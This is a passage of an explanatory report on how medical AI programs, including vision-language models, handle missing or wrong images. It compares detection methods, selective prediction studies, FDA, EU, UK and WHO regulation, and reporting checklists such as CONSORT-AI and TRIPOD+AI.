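The gain in accuracy with the real image is fairly uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 12.5 points. Three of the four benchmarks also supplied training data, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with their questions.

The last two rows are more worrying. CORAL changed its answer less often than the original model when the image was scrambled, and its accuracy improved more without an image than with one. Perhaps the original model often declined or gave no usable answer when it had no image, whereas CORAL learned to give a short answer every time. If so, the training made it worse at handling a missing image. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge the scrambled-image result but don't report how often either model declined.

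The choice of look-alikes may also have weakened the training. Some had a similarity of 1.00 to the original after rounding, so the two pictures could be practically identical. If they were, the training would reward the model for changing an answer that should stay the same.

### Withholding uncertain answers

In selective prediction, the model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, and the other cases go to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Coverage has a different meaning in conformal prediction, where it describes a predicted range.

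Suppose the program's more likely answer is "no collapsed lung" for all of the 1,000 emergency patients, and it answers only when it is at least 95% confident.

| | Sent to a doctor | Answered by the program | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With X-rays | 67, of whom 18 have a collapsed lung | 933, of whom 2 have a collapsed lung | 93.3% | 0.2% |
| Without X-rays | None | 1,000, of whom 20 have a collapsed lung | 100% | 2% |

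With the X-rays, selective prediction sends patients with a positive reading to a doctor, because the program is only 73% confident about them, and the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%. Without the X-rays, the program is 98% confident about everyone and sends nobody to a doctor. A threshold of 99% would solve the problem here, but not for a condition that affects one patient in 500, where the program would be 99.8% confident without any image.

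Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested the approach in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, using intensive-care records and chest X-rays from the same hospital data as MIMIC-IV. They trained fusion models to identify 25 conditions, such as kidney failure. Every patient had both inputs, so the study tests whether confidence is useful in general but not whether it reveals a missing input.

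MedFuse, the best of three fusion designs, had an AUROC of 0.739 across all patients. When Lechuga López and colleagues withheld increasing numbers of uncertain cases, its AUROC on the remaining ones averaged 0.705, so withholding cases seemed to worsen its performance. They attribute this to poor calibration for patients who have a condition. The average calibration error was 49 percentage points among those patients, compared with only 2 points overall.

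Neither measure proves that the model withheld the wrong cases. In the example with X-rays, the AUROC is 0.925 for all 1,000 patients. It falls to 0.5 among the 933 whom the program answers, because they all have the same reading and can't be ranked, even though the error rate has fallen by nine-tenths. Measuring calibration only among patients who have the condition is also misleading. Without X-rays, the correct estimate of 2% would count as an error of 98 percentage points for each of the 20 patients with a collapsed lung.

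The study still shows that a confidence threshold can miss patients with rare conditions. Among patients with upper respiratory disease, one of the rarer groups of conditions, MedFuse put the average probability of the disease at only about 8%, an error of 92 points. A confidence threshold would not have sent these patients to a doctor, because MedFuse ruled out the disease with high confidence. Giving rare conditions more weight during training raised the average AUROC after withholding low-confidence predictions to 0.764, but the gains for individual conditions were rarely statistically significant, and the overall calibration error more than doubled. A hospital would learn more by counting how many patients with each condition are among the answered cases.

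### What each method can catch

| Method | No image, or a black one | Image of the wrong kind | Another patient's image of the right kind | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File, header and blank checks | Yes | If the header shows the error | If the header shows the error | The file and order list |
| Comparing question and image | Yes | Usually | Poorly | The image and question |
| Asking again without the image | Yes, by design | No published test | Unlikely | At least two runs of the model |
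| Probes on activations | Not reported separately | Often | Less often | The model's internals |
| Training to decline | Nearly always | Usually | Sometimes | The model's weights |
| Look-alike training | Refusals not reported | Refusals not reported | Refusals not reported | The model's weights |
| Confidence threshold | Not if the condition is rare | No published test | Unlikely | The model's probabilities or repeated answers |

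The column for another patient's image probably makes the methods look better than they would be in practice, because the benchmarks often use images that don't contain the answer, such as a scan of a different organ. If the program receives another patient's chest X-ray, it can still answer a question about a collapsed lung, but the answer will describe the other patient. Neither comparing the question with the image nor checking the model's confidence can reveal this error, so the program would still need a photograph or an earlier X-ray of the right patient.

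None of these studies tested its method on patients during their care. The closest is the primary care trial of IDx-DR, which included the system's image-quality check. A similar trial of a detector for vision-language models would also have to record what happens after a refusal, because a refusal helps the man with chest pain only if somebody then finds his X-ray or takes another one.

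## What regulators and reporting standards ask for

Studies of checks for missing inputs don't oblige developers to build them into products, but regulators can make such a check a condition of sale. Reporting standards can require researchers to disclose how they handled patients with missing data. Several regulatory documents and reporting standards mention missing or poor inputs, but far fewer call for removing an input and recording what the software does.

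### The FDA's advice on decision-support software

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is usually a medical device, which the FDA regulates. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
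- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in January, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. For software to meet the condition on independent review, the agency recommends that the output show relevant patient facts and any unknowns, such as "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values." This is the most explicit official request for flagging among the documents described here.

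In one of the FDA's examples, a program lists treatments for kidney failure, and its output indicates whether any information it expected from the medical record was missing. In another, a program uses daily step counts to suggest follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease, and it reports how many days have no count. The FDA also advises developers to avoid information overload by putting the facts that matter most to the decision first. That would help when warnings are so numerous that users skip them.

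The advice is not binding. The agency notes that "should" in its guidance means a suggestion, and developers can satisfy the law in another way. But the legal condition is binding, so a developer who hides missing inputs may lose the exemption if clinicians can't review the basis for the recommendations. The March webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) shortened the item to "knowns/unknowns" and left out the examples of missing and corrupted data, so a developer who relied on the slides could overlook them.

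A larger limit is that the passage describes how software can stay outside device regulation, while the agency's examples show that most of the software in the experiments and hospital studies would be regulated as devices.

| Software | FDA's treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists treatments for kidney failure from the medical record | Not a device | A clinician has the time and information to check it |
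| Summarizes a radiologist's written findings and proposes one diagnosis | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | It doesn't read the image, and a clinician finalizes the report |
| Does the same but also analyzes the image | Device | It analyzes a medical image |
| Sounds an alarm for sepsis | Device | It gives a specific output for an urgent decision |
| Watches hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings for deterioration | Device | Repeated readings form a pattern, and the decision is urgent |
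| Calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose | Device | It advises a patient, and the decision is urgent |

Both programs used for the man with chest pain are devices because they analyze his X-ray. A triage program that used only his vital signs and the nurse's note would probably be a device too, since emergency clinicians have little time to review its reasoning.

The FDA advises the makers of a kidney-treatment list to flag missing data, but the same document has no such advice for software that reads X-rays. This difference makes some sense because exempt software, such as the list, reaches clinicians without FDA review, so its users need enough information to catch its errors. For many devices, the agency reviews the evidence before sale and can ask the manufacturer what happens when an input is missing. It is hard to tell from outside whether reviewers do ask.

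### Rules for software that is a device

The FDA's quality-system rules, which have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026, require device manufacturers to manage risk by identifying hazards during design, reducing them and keeping records. A missing X-ray is a foreseeable hazard for software that reads X-rays, so a careful manufacturer should already have identified it. However, the rules don't specify which hazards to consider, and the records normally stay with the manufacturer.

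More specific duties come from special controls, which the FDA writes when it authorizes the first device of a new type. They bind every later device of that type. The controls for retinal diagnostic software, which followed the authorization of IDx-DR in 2018, are the most detailed on poor inputs. Manufacturers must do the following:

- describe how the camera affects the software's performance and set minimum specifications for it
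- plan for failures of any component that could lead to an incorrect patient report
- provide training in how to take good images, and test whether it works
- warn users about the factors that reduce image quality

The regulation doesn't specifically require the software to refuse a poor photograph. IDx-DR refuses them because its developers built and tested a quality check. The controls also require a trial under the anticipated conditions of use, which shows how often patients get no result because of that check.

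Viz LVO was the first of a type of software that moves urgent scans up a radiologist's queue. The special controls for this type instead require the labeling to describe situations in which the device may fail or perform worse than expected, such as when image quality is poor. A hospital can learn from the labeling that failures are possible, but a stroke team that receives no alert can't learn from it whether the software has failed on a particular scan.

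#### A draft for all AI devices

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, published in January 2025 and marked "Not for implementation," would cover AI devices of every type. It recommends what manufacturers should submit for review and how they should manage a device after sale. According to *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, the labeling should include information on the model's inputs, its performance, how the manufacturer monitors it and "all known limitations."

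A duty to disclose only known limitations can give manufacturers a reason not to test, unless they are also required to test. Suppose a report-drafting program describes clear lungs whenever an X-ray fails to arrive. If the manufacturer has tested this, the labeling should disclose it, but a manufacturer that has never tried the program without an X-ray has no known limitation to disclose.

The FDA earlier put the final version of the draft guidance on its B-list, which is for documents it publishes if resources permit. The final version is now among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). It would still be a recommendation once published.

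### Generative AI and general-purpose chatbots

Rules written for software with one task are hard to apply to vision-language models, because users can ask these models anything. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and asked for comments by October 19. The agency stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy.

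*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, describes an FDA proposal to place each function on a grid according to how independently it acts and how much harm an incorrect output could do. Higher-risk functions would need more evidence. Testing would start with benchmarks covering ten elements, from clinical knowledge to performance in different patient groups. Four of the ten relate to missing inputs.

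| Element | What the FDA wants to test | Connection with a missing input |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration, uncertainty and deferral | Whether the device is falsely confident | A confident report without an X-ray should fail |
| Information gathering | Follow-up questions and premature conclusions | The device should ask for a fact it needs |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, reworded questions, changes in the order of inputs | Removing an input would fit here, but isn't among the examples |
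| Agentic competence | Whether the device recognizes errors in the tools it uses | A failed request to the image archive is such an error |

A developer could pass every example in the table's third row without ever withholding an image. Rewording the question is an especially weak substitute for withholding the image, because a model that ignores the image can still give consistent answers.

Other parts of the proposal would make a missing-input test more realistic. The agency wants to evaluate the finished product as a hospital would use it. Testing only the underlying model could miss mirages that the product's instructions encourage. The proposal also counts excessive refusal as a failure, so a developer couldn't pass by making a device reject every doubtful X-ray.

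After the benchmarks, some devices would go through what the FDA calls clinical confirmation. One option is shadow deployment, in which the device runs on real patients' data while its outputs stay hidden from care providers. This would expose the device to real failed uploads and late results without putting patients at risk. But somebody would have to record which inputs arrived, or errors caused by missing or late inputs would look like ordinary misreadings.

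The same problem affects monitoring after sale. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterward, a trade that Innolitics strongly supports. One form of monitoring would have independent clinicians review a sample of inputs and outputs. If one X-ray in 1,000 never reaches the program and clinicians review 500 random cases, there is a 61% chance that none of them has a missing X-ray. Monitoring is good for finding unexpected failures, but it is an inefficient way to find one that a developer can deliberately produce in an afternoon.

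#### When a chatbot counts as a device

The FDA regulates products by their intended use. According to Innolitics, a function built on a language model is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, but the model itself is not. Under the FDA's guidance on decision support, software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, although the agency chooses not to enforce device rules for some low-risk functions.

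A general-purpose chatbot falls between these positions. Its maker can present it as an assistant for any subject, but people can still upload a photograph of a mole and ask whether it is cancer. The answer matters as much to them as one from a medical product, but the chatbot may not have had a medical review. Most of the models that described missing images in the experiments were general-purpose.

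Accounts differ on whether any regulated product uses generative AI. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses it in a regulated way. Innolitics cites UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025 for a narrow function under a clinician's supervision. UpDoc combines a conversational language model with a fixed protocol that determines what the system does, so the model doesn't make medical decisions freely. The two sources may define generative AI in a device differently, or UpDoc may have been cleared but not yet have reached the market.

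In the discussion paper, the agency considers placing patient-facing functions higher on the risk grid because patients can't check the output. It also takes the view that adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an answer less directive. The same reasoning applies to a missing image, because a general warning that AI can make mistakes appears under every answer, and users can't tell from it which answers were written without the image.

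### Europe, the United Kingdom and the WHO

Two European Union laws cover diagnostic AI, and one of them, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, already applies. It requires software to perform reliably and requires manufacturers to reduce the risks that follow from a "single fault condition," meaning that one protective measure has failed or one abnormal condition is present. A broken link to the X-ray archive could reasonably count. As in the United States, whether software is a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer intends, so a general-purpose chatbot can fall outside the regulation.

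The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. These include AI medical devices that need an assessment by an outside body, as most diagnostic software does. The duties that matter most for missing inputs are spread over several articles:

- **Robustness (Article 15).** The system must be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies," including those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. Backup and fail-safe plans are among the suggested means.
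- **Instructions for use (Article 13).** The provider must describe known or foreseeable circumstances that can affect accuracy and, where appropriate, give specifications for the input data.
- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The people in charge must be able to detect anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system, and disregard its output.
- **Input data (Article 26).** A hospital that controls the input data must make sure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.
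- **Records (Article 12).** The system must be able to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation.

Together these duties come close to requiring a flag for missing inputs, because a doctor can't oversee a program that doesn't show when an X-ray is missing, and a hospital can't check inputs it doesn't know are absent. But this is an inference from general duties, which a manufacturer could interpret less strictly. For example, a log of which inputs arrived for each patient would make silent failures much easier to trace, but the Act's article on records leaves the choice of events to log fairly open for medical devices. Technical standards written to support the Act could settle such details, including whether testing must involve removing inputs.

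The EU AI Act lets manufacturers combine the testing and documentation it requires with what they already do for the Medical Device Regulation.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 would apply them from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2, 2028, at the latest. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would no longer apply to them directly. That move would leave the more broadly worded Medical Device Regulation as the main protection against a missing input.

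In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also regulates software according to its intended purpose. With the FDA and Health Canada, it published ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2021. Under two of them, users should receive clear information on matters such as acceptable inputs and known limitations, and testing should reflect clinically relevant conditions. Those conditions surely include a hospital in which some images arrive late or not at all, but the principles are not binding and leave that decision to the developer. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that officials from the two agencies discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI in October 2026.

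In January 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on large multimodal models in health, warning that these models can produce false, inaccurate, biased or incomplete statements and that clinicians may over-rely on them. The WHO recommends that governments require independent audits, after release, of models that many people use. An auditor could easily include questions with the image removed, but the WHO warns about false statements in general, whether or not an input is missing.

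### Standards for reporting studies

Reporting standards are checklists of what a research paper should contain. They have no legal force, but many journals ask authors to follow them, and regulators and hospitals rely on the resulting papers. Some standards are more explicit about missing inputs than the laws are.

CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items to the usual checklist for randomized trials when the treatment involves AI. One is to describe how researchers assessed and handled poor-quality or unavailable input data, and another is to analyze the AI's errors. Readers can then work out whether the AI's accuracy holds for all patients or only for those whose scans it could process.

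Plana, Shung and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care*, reviewed 41 trials and found that 38 (93%) did not address poor-quality or unavailable inputs. Some of the trials began before CONSORT-AI existed, so the figure is a better measure of common practice than of noncompliance with the guideline.

A later review of 65 trials looks more encouraging overall, but it reveals little about missing inputs. *Concordance of Randomised Controlled Trials for Artificial Intelligence Interventions with the CONSORT-AI Reporting Guidelines* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) found that the typical trial reported 90% of the AI items that applied to it. A trial that reports 13 of the 14 items scores 93%, even if the omitted item is how it handled patients whose images were unavailable.

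STARD-AI, published in 2025, is a reporting checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy. It builds on the STARD checklist, which has long included items on how researchers handled missing data and results that were neither positive nor negative. How they handle these can considerably change a product's apparent accuracy, as it did for the stroke program e-CTA.

Under TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, researchers who develop or test prediction models should report how they handled missing data, as they should under its predecessor. They should also explain how people using the model should assess and handle poor-quality or unavailable inputs. This second request is unusual because it concerns the model's use in practice, beyond the study. For a fusion model, an adequate explanation would cover what the program does when a patient has no X-ray and what the nurse sees on the screen.

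A paper can meet every item on these checklists without reporting a test in which an input was removed. For example, researchers can satisfy the CONSORT-AI item by writing that they excluded patients without an image. That disclosure is useful, but it doesn't show what the product would have done for those patients.

#### A checklist for vision-language models

Sadanandan, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthiness Evaluation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, looked at what researchers test beyond accuracy. They searched five databases for peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and March 2026, and included the 34 that evaluated at least one aspect of a medical model's trustworthiness.

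| What the study evaluated | Studies (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Robustness | 14 |
| Hallucination | 9 |
| Performance on different kinds of data | 6 |
| Visual grounding (whether answers rest on the image) | 5 |
| Interpretability | 4 |
| Fairness | 4 |
| Calibration and uncertainty | 2 |
| Safety | 2 |

Only five studies (15%) used any image-reliance control, which tests whether a model's answers depend on the image. The share among all published evaluations is probably lower, because the review excluded studies that measured only accuracy. But the researchers tracked 29 preprints separately, and much recent work on missing images first appeared as preprints, so practice may be improving faster than these figures show.

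Sadanandan and colleagues propose the eight-item Minimum Trustworthiness Evaluation Checklist (MiTEC) for authors, reviewers and regulators. They name grounding controls, calibration, fairness and safeguards during use as the largest gaps. A journal accepted the paper in late October 2026, so it is too early to know whether researchers will follow the checklist.

*Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, another recent review, also proposes a minimum standard, drawing on the AI Act, TRIPOD+AI and the principles of good machine learning practice. In its audit of 13 representative studies, only four had human experts assess the output.

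### Specific tests or general duties

The table compares the main documents. The last column shows whether each asks for a test in which someone removes an input.

| Document | Binding? | Names missing or poor inputs? | Asks for a removal test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on decision support (2026) | No, though the legal conditions are | Yes, missing and corrupted values | No |
| FDA special controls for retinal software | Yes, for that type | Poor images and component failures | No |
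| FDA special controls for urgent-scan software | Yes, for that type | Poor image quality | No |
| FDA draft on AI devices (2025) | No | Labeling covers inputs and known limitations | Not in the labeling list |
| FDA discussion paper on generative AI (2026) | No | Indirectly, through uncertainty and deferral | Not among the examples for its ten elements |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Yes | Indirectly, through single faults | No |
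| EU AI Act | Yes, but not yet for medical devices | Indirectly, through faults and input data | No |
| Good machine learning practice (US, Canada, UK) | No | Acceptable inputs | No |
| WHO guidance on multimodal models | No | Indirectly, through false or incomplete statements | No |
| CONSORT-AI | Only if a journal requires it | Yes | No |
| STARD-AI | Only if a journal requires it | Missing data and unclear results | No |
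| TRIPOD+AI | Only if a journal requires it | Yes, in the study and in use | No |
| MiTEC | No | Concerned with reliance on the image | Probably, as a form of grounding control |

The documents that mention missing inputs most explicitly are mostly voluntary. Legally binding ones tend to rely on general duties, although the special controls are a partial exception. Whether regulators should go further and require a specific test is debatable.

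One reason to demand it is that regulators can't tell from accuracy figures alone whether a system uses the images it is given. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, a language model that received no X-rays outscored two systems that did.

Removal tests are also cheap because they don't need radiologists. Measuring how well a program reads X-rays requires radiologists to establish the right answers, and they often disagree. When a developer withholds the X-ray, any observation the program reports is invented, even "the lungs are clear." Even a fairly small test is informative. If a program invents no findings in 300 independent trials without an image, its true rate under those conditions is probably below 1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). At a hospital that loses 1,000 X-rays a year, a rate just under 1% could still mean up to ten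 invented reports, so a regulator could ask for a larger test where the stakes are high.

Zafar and colleagues compared accuracy with the real image and with a blank one, but the difference between the two scores can't distinguish refusals from wrong answers. Suppose two programs each answer 80% of questions correctly with the image and none with a blank one. One may have declined every question about the blank image while the other gave a confident wrong answer each time. A safety rule would therefore have to count invented findings, flags and refusals separately.

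The best argument against a specific test is that developers will train their products to pass it. Ahmed and colleagues trained a model with black images as the only invalid examples. It would have passed a black-image test, although it had become worse at handling wrong images. A fixed official test could also miss the effects of wording or answer order, and it would be out of date as soon as hospitals began to lose data in a new way.

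Under general duties, a manufacturer remains responsible even for hazards that no regulator thought of. General duties also allow for differences between products. A retinal camera program needs a strict check on image quality, while a score built from dozens of routine measurements should tolerate a missing cholesterol result. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the FDA's idea of matching evidence to risk, and warns that a framework badly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools or discourage investment.

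That warning is fair for expensive trials, but it applies much less to a test that takes a few hours of computing. The weakness of general duties is that outsiders can't see how a manufacturer has applied them. One company can meet a duty to manage risk by testing every combination of missing inputs, and another by telling users to make sure the data are complete.

The two approaches work better together. A regulator could require manufacturers to report what their finished product does when each important input is absent, unreadable or from another patient. It could let manufacturers choose the exact images and wording but reserve some cases for an independent tester, so that they couldn't train the product on the whole test. Hospitals could then compare the results across products. The FDA's proposal for shared benchmarks with independent adjudicators could accommodate this without a new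 law.

There is also disagreement about who should do the work. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments on its discussion paper, with competing advice. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health care provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. This is right for the model's behavior, since a hospital can't retrain a commercial model or examine its internal numbers, and a busy doctor can't be expected to discover a mirage by reading a fluent report.

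The developer, however, doesn't control the hospital's network. A program that flags every missing X-ray in the developer's tests may never do so in a hospital whose archive replaces a failed image with yesterday's. Only someone at the hospital can discover this, for example by placing an order for a test patient, withholding the X-ray and checking what appears on the doctor's screen. Staff could repeat the test after every update to the archive, the record system or the model.
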